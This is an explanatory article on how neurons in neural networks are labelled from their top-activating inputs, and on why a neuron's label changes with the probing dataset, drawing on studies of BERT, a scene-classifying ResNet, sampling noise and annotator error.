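# Why a neuron's label changes with the dataset: unrelated features, one broad feature, or an arbitrary direction

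## How does a neuron get its label, and where does the dataset come in?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list by multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed function. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input, perhaps 0.1 for one sentence and 7.3 for the next. Nobody decides beforehand what a neuron should represent. Training adjusts the multipliers until the outputs are good, and neurons in the middle layers come to represent whatever helped produce those outputs, if they represent anything.

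To understand a network, researchers often start by labeling its neurons with short descriptions of what each one responds to. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Researchers do this partly for safety, because looking inside a network might reveal that it relies on a biased shortcut, which its outputs may not show. But a label can depend on which inputs the researcher used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to detect song titles in questions from Quora, but dates or historical events in Wikipedia.

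### From activations to a label

To label a neuron, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset (or a corpus, if it is text), through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. They then read the few inputs with the highest activations and describe what they have in common. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the search for these top examples as perhaps the simplest way to characterise a neuron from data.

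Bolukbasi and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a language model from Google. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences in a given corpus that activated it most. Two annotators then read the ten sentences and noted any property they shared, which could be a topic, a phrase or their length.

Labelling neurons by hand is impractical for networks with hundreds of thousands of them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes an automated method in which the language model GPT-4 labels the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the details. OpenAI's team ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's own training data through the network, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For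 each of the 307,200 neurons, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts containing the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a label. To check the label, GPT-4 used it alone to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8.

The label is based on the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that activate the neuron most. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the excerpts, and which five they are depends on the dataset. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

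An older method for image networks replaces reading with measurement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset called Broden, which covers over a thousand named concepts and in which most pictures carry outlines of the objects, parts and materials they contain. For each neuron, the method keeps only the picture locations with the strongest 0.5% of activations and measures their overlap with each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. The highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label if its score exceeds 0.04, which is a fairly low threshold.

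### Three things that go by the name of neuron

These projects did not all label the same kind of object, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state (or residual stream), and each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the hidden state. It maps h to a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry separately, and maps the result back to the original size. One common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP neurons are the entries of the longer list just after σ is applied. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them in each of its 48 layers, and OpenAI labelled these neurons.

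Each neuron in the BERT study is one of the 768 entries in the model's hidden state. Bolukbasi and colleagues summarized each sentence using the final layer's hidden state at a special marker that opens every input. "Neuron 221" is entry 221 of that hidden state.

In a convolutional network, which processes images, each channel applies one small filter across the whole picture and produces a map of activations rather than a single number. Bau and colleagues compared the whole map with the outlines in Broden. Others reduce the map to its average or maximum and sort pictures by that number, as one would sort sentences.

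Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word "neuron" for cases where the network's design singles out the individual coordinates, as σ does in an MLP. By that usage, entry 221 of BERT's hidden state, the best-known case of a shifting label, is not a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of coordinates that could account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons than with coordinates of the MLP's output, the shorter list that the block adds back to the hidden state. So there is less reason to expect a meaning from a single coordinate of the hidden state than from a single MLP neuron.

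### The label as a formula

A label can look like a fact about the neuron. Written out formally, it is a fact about the neuron and a dataset together. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a neuron as a function f that takes an input and returns an activation. They treat a concept as a function c that takes an input and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present. The label is then

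ĉ = the concept c in C for which sim(f, c; D) is highest,

where C is the set of candidate concepts, D is the probing dataset, and sim is some measure of how closely the two functions agree on the inputs in D. IoU is one such measure.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the role of D with a small example. Suppose a neuron is active only for pets, and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The middle column below gives the paper's IoU scores for four candidate labels, and the right-hand column gives the scores after removing the cat.

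| Candidate label | IoU, all six pictures | IoU, without the cat |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With all six pictures, the correct label wins. Removing the cat doesn't change the neuron, but "dog" and "pet" now tie. Even careful labelling can't separate them, because the dataset no longer contains a pet that isn't a dog.

The dataset influences the label through its inputs, and often also through the concepts it names. If we put the cat back but remove "pet" from the list of candidates, "dog" has the highest score, 0.67. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, a neuron that matches a concept missing from Broden will not score well. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the same image network using two different parts of Broden. For one neuron, they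 got "pool-table" from one part and "horse" from the other. The dataset's concepts have less influence when a person or a language model writes the label freely, without a fixed list, but even then the label will rarely name something that the top examples do not suggest.

Reading only the top examples also can't show that a label is too broad. It checks what share of the strongly activating inputs fit the label, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that "animal" gets a perfect score on that measure, just as "pet" does. Only the inputs that don't activate the neuron (the bear, the monkey, the flamingo) show that "animal" is too broad.

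A larger dataset does not necessarily solve the problem. The guarantees that Yan and colleagues prove assume that the inputs are a random sample from one underlying source. More inputs from that source bring the estimate of sim closer to its true value for that source, but give no information about its value for another. For example, a million Quora questions would show very precisely how neuron 221 behaves on Quora questions, but not how it behaves on other text.

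The datasets used for labelling vary a lot. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists three projects that labelled neurons in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. One used chat logs and web pages, another used a mixed collection called The Pile, and the third used a web corpus called C4.

### Features, directions and dictionaries

Explaining why a label might change requires distinguishing what the network represents from what the labeller wrote down. A property of the input that the network represents is usually called a feature, whether or not any one neuron matches it. The curve detectors in image networks are a standard example. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define and settled, loosely, on a property for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it distinguishes "cat" and "car", which seem to be two features,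 from "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a feature must affect what the network does.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Every direction has an activation, so researchers can sort inputs by that activation and label the direction the same way they label a neuron. In the lists of numbers that language models use for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender.

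A basis is the set of axes used to write a point down. A street corner in Manhattan is the same place whether one gives it by avenue and street or by distance north and east. A basis is privileged when the network's design gives features a reason to line up with its axes, as σ does for the neurons inside an MLP. To illustrate a basis that is not privileged, Elhage and colleagues imagine scrambling the coordinates of a word's list of numbers with a reversible transformation and building the reverse transformation into the next weights. The network behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now has different top examples, and so presumably a different label. They also class the hidden state of a transformer as having no privileged basis. Whether the axes of trained networks really are special has to be tested by experiment.

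A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent about 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. A neuron whose axis points at one corner would therefore respond to three of the five features, one strongly and two weakly. Superposition in large language models is a widely held hypothesis, but Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis.

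If features do overlap in this way, one can try to separate them with a sparse dictionary. This is a learned set of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, that rebuilds each list of activations from just a few of those directions. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, the columns of D (here the dictionary, not the dataset) are the directions, and nearly all the entries of z are zero. The activations for a sentence about a Paris court case might be rebuilt from a "law" direction and a "France" direction, each in some amount, with zeros for thousands of others. Each learned unit is called a latent. It is an estimate of a feature and can be wrong. The two main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations, and transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for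 comparison had eight times as many latents as the layer had dimensions.

### Three explanations for a changing label

A neuron may get the label "dog" from one dataset and a quite different label from another. Some of these differences come from chance or careless labelling, since five or ten examples are not many. There are three explanations for the rest.

The neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and suspension bridges. Its top examples from each dataset then show whichever of these features that dataset contains. *NeuronScope* (2026) represents this by splitting the strongly activating texts into K groups, each of which activates the neuron because of a different concept. The natural remedy is a sparse dictionary, which should give dogs and bridges separate latents.

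The neuron may instead carry one broad feature, such as pets, which looks like dogs in one dataset and like cats in another. The remedy is then to test the neuron on more varied inputs until the label covers the whole feature, since there are no separate features to untangle. For example, *From Input to Output* (2026), a paper on labelling the latents of sparse autoencoders, describes a method that tests candidate words in short fixed templates instead of relying on a corpus to contain them. It reports that one latent activated strongly on "in the" and on its counterparts in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, a pattern missing from the examples in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such units.

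We may not be able to tell from the labels alone whether a neuron represents unrelated features or one broad feature. A network could represent some property that song titles and historical dates share, even if people see no connection between them.

The third possibility is that the neuron is an arbitrary direction with no meaning of its own. Its top examples in any one dataset would still share something, because inputs that lie close together inside the network tend to be alike, but no single meaning would connect its labels across datasets. The remedy is to label a better set of directions instead of the neurons. That set is often a sparse dictionary too, so a dictionary whose labels change less between datasets would not by itself show whether the original neuron mixed several features or had no meaning.

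## How much do labels change when the dataset changes?

Two studies have labelled the same neurons using different datasets and compared the labels. One looked at the language model BERT, and the other at a network that sorts photographs by scene. Both found that a neuron's label often changes completely, though it is hard to say exactly how often.

### Neuron 221

When Bolukbasi and colleagues first studied BERT on a single corpus, many of the 768 entries in its final hidden state seemed to have clear meanings. Many of those meanings disappeared when they tried to confirm them on different text. The team ended up using four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset QNLI, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

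Neuron 221 is their main example. On Quora, its top examples are questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Tears for Fears' "Mad World". On the QNLI passages, they describe dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and Everton entering talks about a new stadium on 16 June 2006. In the novels, characters handle small objects, taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who read only one of these lists would have a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

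The "song titles" label may reflect the Quora dataset as much as neuron 221. A few Quora questions are in the top ten for many neurons. The most frequent, about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song, appears in 56 of the 768 top-ten lists, and a request for songs like one by Noel Gallagher appears in 40. BERT's representations of these questions are unusually far from those of the others, so the questions get extreme activations on many coordinates at once. The most distant 1% of Quora questions fill 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons had top examples full of nested quotation marks, as the song questions are. But outliers can't fully explain why labels change, because labels still differed between corpora after the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

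### What the annotators found

To see whether neuron 221 was typical, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and gave annotators ten sentences at a time. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were a neuron's top examples or chosen at random. A pattern counted only if it covered at least three of the ten sentences. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

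| Corpus | Sentences | Top examples of a neuron | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 164,246 | 3 of 5 sets | 0 of 5 sets |
| QNLI (Wikipedia passages) | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All four | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The samples are small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too wide to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 91% for the neurons and about 5% to 31% for the random sets. The patterns in the neurons' top examples also covered more of the sentences, an average of 6.8 out of ten compared with 5.1 for the random sets. So a neuron's top examples in a given corpus usually have something in common, although the same was true of randomly chosen directions. The test was lenient in that both annotators had to find a pattern, but not necessarily the same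 one.

There is less evidence that the pattern changes from corpus to corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues merged annotations that meant the same thing and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They describe the sample as 25 randomly selected neurons, but the table has 25 sets in total, spread over four corpora. If each set came from a different neuron, nobody compared any neuron across corpora, and the average of 2.5 would make little sense. If the same neurons recurred, at most five could have appeared in all four corpora, because there are only five Quora sets. Assuming that no neuron appears twice in one corpus, the eight QNLI sets came from eight different neurons, so the sample had between eight and 25 neurons. The paper does not give the exact number.

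The average of 2.5 also can't be turned into a percentage of neurons whose labels change, because annotators could write down several patterns for the same ten sentences. If every set had exactly one pattern, a neuron that kept one label in all four corpora would score 1, and a neuron with a new label each time would score 4. With several patterns per set, a neuron could score 2 or 3 even if the corpus never changed. The paper also doesn't report how many distinct patterns annotators find for a neuron within a single corpus, which would be a useful comparison.

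The content of the patterns is more informative. The novels produced "flirtation" and "quoted speech", Wikipedia produced "school districts" and "Olympic facts", and Quora produced "programming" and "school exam questions", all of which are common in their respective corpora. A neuron could not get the label "flirtation" from a collection of census reports, whatever it responds to.

BERT's hidden states also differ between the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell from the hidden state which corpus a sentence came from, and it easily identified most of the corpora. They then compared each neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its top ten in another. The two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top example from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so if the two corpora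 had been pooled, all ten top examples would have come from one corpus and the label would have been based on that corpus alone.

### An image network labelled twice

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied many more neurons and labelled them with a program, Network Dissection, instead of people. Their network was a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the channels of its second-to-last layer twice, once using 19,733 pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once using 10,103 pictures from the Pascal dataset, both of which are parts of Broden.

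In all, 123 channels scored above the program's threshold of 0.04 on both datasets. These five show the range of results, with the IoU score of each label in brackets:

| Channel | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
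| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the labels for channels 9 and 318 as the same or similar, and the other three pairs as very different. In the main text, they count 60 of the 123 channels (49%) as having very different labels. In the supplement, they count 69 (56%), which they call a majority. They don't explain the discrepancy or give a rule for what counts as very different. Some pairs in their full list are borderline, such as "sea" and "boat", or "bed" and "curtain", and nine such decisions would account for the gap. Both counts are about half of the channels.

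The figure would be much higher if a label counted as unchanged only when both datasets gave exactly the same word. Only about two dozen of the 123 channels meet that standard, partly because the datasets name things differently. ADE20k has "plane" and "autobus" where Pascal has "airplane" and "bus". But some of the changed labels were weak to begin with. "Tent" and "washer" barely passed the threshold, so channels 257 and 384 got a good label only when the pictures came from Pascal.

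The 123 channels are also a selected group. That layer of a ResNet18 has 512 channels, and the other 389 missed the threshold on at least one of the datasets. If a channel gets a label from Pascal and none from ADE20k, its label has also changed with the dataset, but the channel isn't counted.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's, while chairs appear at more similar rates, 13.5% and 16.7%. Pictures of the same kind of scene also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

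Such a difference can change a label. Network Dissection uses only the 0.5% of picture locations where a channel is most active. Suppose a dog fills a tenth of any picture it appears in. Dogs would then cover 0.05% of locations in ADE20k and 1.2% in Pascal. In ADE20k, even a perfect dog detector would have nine tenths of its area on something else, so its IoU with "dog" could not exceed 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. In Pascal, the limit would be 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. Real detectors fall well short of the limit. The same channel could easily get the label "dog" from Pascal and, from ADE20k, either no label or the name of whatever filled the rest of its area.

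Polysemantic channels are another possible cause, but Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for them and concluded that they were not the main one.

They also ran the comparison in reverse, looking for the direction that matches a given concept. For each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the pictures, they trained one classifier on ADE20k and one on Pascal to detect the concept from the network's activations. A classifier's weights form a direction, so the two directions for a concept should be similar if the choice of dataset doesn't matter. Their average cosine similarity was 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The classifiers worked well, so poor detection doesn't explain the low similarity. The result shows that the interpretation of directions, like that of single neurons, depends on the dataset. The network may still represent a ceiling or a rock the same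 way in both datasets, because many different directions can separate the same pictures almost equally well.

When two datasets give different labels, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend trusting the one that most resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and retrained it to reproduce the original network's predictions, using only the pictures in one probing dataset. The retrained network's predictions matched the original's 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By that measure, ADE20k is the better choice for labeling this network's neurons, but neither dataset comes close to covering what the network learned to do.

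### What neither study tested

Both studies kept the network and the labelling method fixed, changed the dataset, and compared the labels. In both, a label from one dataset was a poor guide to the label from another, across a language model and an image model, and across human labellers and a program. This is a good reason to distrust any label based on a single narrow dataset.

These two studies are not enough to estimate how often labels change in general. The BERT result depends on a few dozen sets of sentences, and the image result depends on one layer of one network, which Ramaswamy and colleagues list as a limitation. Both networks are old and small by today's standards, and neither study covers the MLP neurons of a language model, which most current labelling projects describe.

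Also, neither study reports a control in which the neurons are labelled twice, from separate samples of the same dataset. Some labels would presumably change even then, and only the changes beyond that number are due to the difference between datasets.

Finally, neither study ran a causal test, such as switching a neuron off to see what the network gets worse at. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes such a test by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Without a test like this, we can't tell from the lists of top examples whether neuron 221 affects BERT's predictions when the text is about songs, or dates, or neither.

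### Current language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis on other models, on the hidden states of individual tokens, and on earlier layers of BERT, which they had checked only informally. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication on the MLP neurons of a current language model. Researchers have mostly cited the result as a warning. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, conclude from it that researchers should choose the probing dataset carefully or confirm labels on several datasets. In late 2025, Yan and colleagues still described the probing dataset as a "previously overlooked" part of the method.

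The large labelling projects don't show how much labels change with the dataset, because they combine their corpora before labelling. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They mixed equal numbers of excerpts from a million chatbot conversations and from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, to bring out a wide range of behaviour. *NeuronScope* pools the same two sources. Pooling is sensible if the aim is one good label per neuron. To test whether chats and web pages lead to different labels, researchers could label 1,000 neurons separately from each source. This would cost only around $90, based on Choi and colleagues' figure of about $0.046 per neuron.

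*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It introduces a method that splits a neuron's weights into parts, describes each part, and combines the descriptions into a label. The paper compares this method with a more common one, which labels a neuron from its top 20 examples in The Pile and the words that best match its weights. For each of 150 random MLP neurons in the same Llama model, another language model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the label that explained it better.

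On new texts from The Pile that activated the neurons most strongly, the labels based on top examples nearly tied with the competing labels. They lost more clearly on the top texts from FineWeb, and they also lost clearly on texts from The Pile that activated the neurons less strongly (those ranked 100th to 500th). The FineWeb result could mean that these labels were partly about The Pile, but a label based on a neuron's strongest responses may also be too narrow in any corpus. The competing labels depended on The Pile too, since the descriptions of the parts drew on examples from it. A label that lost the comparison could still be correct, and nobody relabelled the neurons using FineWeb to see whether the labels would change.

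*RACE* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It ranks a model's neurons separately on mathematics problems, programming problems and Wikipedia text, and selects the highest-ranked ones for each. Only about 8.5% of the selected MLP neurons were common to all three domains. The overlap was about three times as large for the outputs of the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The small overlap among MLP neurons makes it more plausible that labels change with the dataset, but *RACE* doesn't test what the selected neurons respond to. A neuron could drop out of the selection for mathematics and still represent the same thing wherever it is active.

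Some MLP neurons may have steadier labels than others. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights closely match one particular word. When such a neuron is strongly active, it makes the model more likely to predict that word next. Neo and colleagues argue that these neurons may not have the problem found in BERT, because they promote the same word whatever the text is about. To support this, they examined 50 sets of top examples from The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Every set included text from at least two of these datasets, and most included text from four or more.

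That is mildly reassuring, but Neo and colleagues did not label the neurons separately from each smaller dataset, and they picked neurons with an unusually clear function. Even these neurons could get different labels from different datasets. One of them promotes the word "number", and its top examples include both chart positions ("peaked at number one") and identification numbers ("passport number"). Someone who saw only examples from music journalism could conclude that the neuron is about chart positions, and someone who saw only official forms could conclude that it is about identity documents, although it promotes the same word in both.

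## How much change would chance and labelling error produce?

Neither the BERT study nor the scene-network study labelled its neurons twice from the same dataset, so some of the changes they found could be due to chance or to the labelling itself, rather than to anything about the neuron. For instance, two datasets may have different names for the same object, or a labeller may describe a pattern that isn't there.

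### Sampling noise

Yan and colleagues worked out how far a concept's measured agreement with a neuron can be from the true agreement, meaning the value that an unlimited supply of inputs from the same source would give. Their simplest case is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active and the concept present, or the neuron inactive and the concept absent. The bound on the error is

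r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ),

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, n is the number of inputs, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is 10.6 and r is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. All 1,000 measured accuracies are then within 0.023 of their true values. The winning concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best one, since its own score could be 0.023 too high and the best concept's score 0.023 too low. The number of candidates matters little, and a million of them would only raise r to 0.030.

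r is much larger for recall, the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron, because only inputs that contain the concept count towards n. If a concept appears in 10 of the 10,000 inputs, r is √(10.6/20), or about 0.73, which is too large to be useful because recall only ranges from 0 to 1. Reducing r to 0.1 would take about 530 inputs containing the concept, or about 530,000 inputs in total at the same frequency.

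These are worst cases, and most errors will be smaller, but luck can still decide the label. Suppose there are 1,000 rare concepts, each present in ten inputs and with a true recall of 0.5. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but if they vary independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. That concept would become the label, and a new sample would probably produce a different one.

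Accuracy has a tighter bound, but the error can still be larger than the difference between two concepts' scores. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, a neuron is active on 5% of inputs and responds to 90% of the cases of a concept found in 0.1% of inputs. The concept's accuracy is 0.9508. A concept that never appears would score 0.95, because the neuron is usually inactive. The two scores differ by 0.0008, far less than an error of 0.023.

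Yan and colleagues also used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in ResNet-50, an image network, with between 100 and 50,000 pictures from the same collection. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each concept fits each picture. One neuron's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's among "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

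### Relabelling from resampled data

To measure how much labels vary, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw inputs at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have a new dataset of the original size. Some inputs appear in it several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. They label the neuron from each of 100 such datasets. They then report a set of labels, adding the most frequent ones until the set covers the results from at least 95 of the 100 datasets.

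They compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on three image networks. The table shows how often, on average, a neuron received its most common label. The number in brackets is the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Image network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% (2.1) | 66.9% (3.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% (1.3) | 51.2% (5.9) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% (7.0) | 53.7% (5.6) |

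Network Dissection was steadier on the first two networks. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because it uses the location of objects in the picture, but that can't be the full explanation, since the method was much less steady on ConvNeXt-Base.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the control that the two earlier studies lacked. If a neuron's most common label comes up in a share p of runs, two runs will agree with a probability between p² and p. With Network Dissection, sampling noise would therefore change the labels of 21% to 37% of neurons between two runs on ResNet-50, 9% to 17% on ViT-B/16, and 72% to 92% on ConvNeXt-Base. These estimates count every change of word, including those between near-synonyms.

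The bootstrap cannot measure the effect of moving to a different dataset, because a resample of the Quora questions contains only Quora questions. Each of neuron 221's top ten questions has a 63% chance of appearing in a given resample, and the next strongest questions would replace any that are missing. The "song titles" label would therefore probably stay the same in nearly every run, even though it is wrong for Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues prove a minimum probability that their set of labels includes the right one, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a different dataset either. The proof also assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin.

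### Different names for the same thing

Some of the label changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found occurred because ADE20k and Pascal name things differently. The label changed from "autobus" to "bus" for two channels, from "plane" to "airplane" for five, and from "railroad train" to "train" for one. For another five, it changed from "plant" to "potted plant", which is partly a change of meaning, since a potted plant is a narrower category.

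Of the 123 channels, 99 got a different word from each dataset. In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues count 69 of these pairs of words as very different. The other 30 pairs have the same or similar meanings, so differences in naming and precision explain almost a third of the changes in wording. Such differences explain few of the 69, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had already excluded pairs with similar meanings from that count.

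Differences in vocabulary also weaken their evidence against polysemantic channels. For each of the 69 channels, they measured how well the Pascal label fitted the channel on ADE20k's pictures, and how well the ADE20k label fitted it on Pascal's. If both labels fitted well, the channel might respond to both concepts. The Pascal label was "bus", "airplane" or "train" for 18 of these channels, and all 18 scored 0.0 on ADE20k, but this may only be because ADE20k has other names for these things. Channel 172, for example, got "car" from ADE20k and "bus" from Pascal. It scored zero for "bus" on ADE20k, but the table doesn't give its score for "autobus", so it might respond to both cars and buses in either dataset.

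### Patterns that are not there

Bolukbasi and colleagues list annotator error as one of three reasons for their result. Their six annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of ten sentences. They didn't all see the same sets, which may explain some of this nearly threefold difference, but probably not all of it.

At least one annotator also saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of sentences chosen at random. When each annotator's judgements are counted separately, they reported a pattern in 33% of random sets, compared with 84% of the sets of top examples from neurons. If annotators are just as likely to see patterns in top examples that have nothing in common, about 9% of the neuron sets in which they reported a pattern would not really have one. This estimate may be too high, because ten random sentences from Wikipedia can share a real topic.

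Judging a finished label is also error-prone. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the noise in crowd workers' ratings of labels. With a better statistical method for combining the ratings, they needed about a fifth as many for the same accuracy.

Programs can find spurious patterns too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes how several AI interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, similarly produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

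*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that different language models often give contradictory labels to the same latent of a sparse autoencoder. It treats agreement between three labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable, but warns that the models may share biases. One error it looks for is a label that misses a pattern in spelling or word form. For example, a latent might respond to typos such as "freind" and "adress". If the labeller overlooked the typos and described the topic of the texts, the label would change with every new corpus, even though the latent still responded to typos.

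van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared several of these causes directly. They labelled around 250 sparse-autoencoder latents in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then measured how similar each latent's labels were, using a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers (1 means identical).

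| What differed between the labels | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording (paraphrases of one label) | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Which 10 of the top 100 examples the labeller saw | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The labelling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| The corpus (The Pile, C4, Wikipedia or program code) | 0.840 | 0.824 |

The similarity between paraphrases is a reasonable ceiling because they have the same meaning. Changing the corpus lowered similarity by 0.10 to 0.13 from that ceiling, and showing the labeller different examples from the same corpus lowered it by about half as much. A new corpus always brings new examples, so perhaps half of the apparent effect of the corpus comes from the different examples. Changing the labelling model while keeping the same ten examples lowered similarity nearly as much as changing the corpus did, even though one of the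 corpora was program code.

This is the closest anyone has come to the missing control, but it covers latents rather than neurons. Two labelling models may also phrase the same idea differently, which lowers the similarity score. More importantly, this kind of measure tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated sentences, and van der Ben and colleagues don't report the similarity between labels of two different latents. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 0.84 means the labels nearly match or have little in common.

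### How much is left to explain

In the scene network, chance is most likely to have changed the weak labels, which only just passed the threshold of 0.04. The table below separates the 123 channels into those with weak labels and those with stronger ones, using an arbitrary cut-off score of 0.06.

| Labels from ADE20k and Pascal | Channels |
|---|---|
| Same word | 24 |
| Different words, same or similar meaning | 30 |
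| Very different, at least one label below 0.06 | 48 |
| Very different, both labels at 0.06 or above | 21 |

Chance could explain many of the 48. If the scene network were as noisy as ResNet-50, a second sample from the same dataset would change the word for about 26 to 46 of the 123 channels, though some of those changes would be harmless. But a weak label isn't always due to chance. A dog detector would score low on any sample of ADE20k, because so few ADE20k pictures contain dogs. Chance doesn't explain the other 21 well. Channel 47, for example, scored 0.135 for "pool table" on ADE20k and 0.079 for "airplane" on Pascal. So the labels of between 21 and 69 of the 123 channels, or 17% to 56%, changed for some reason other than chance or vocabulary.

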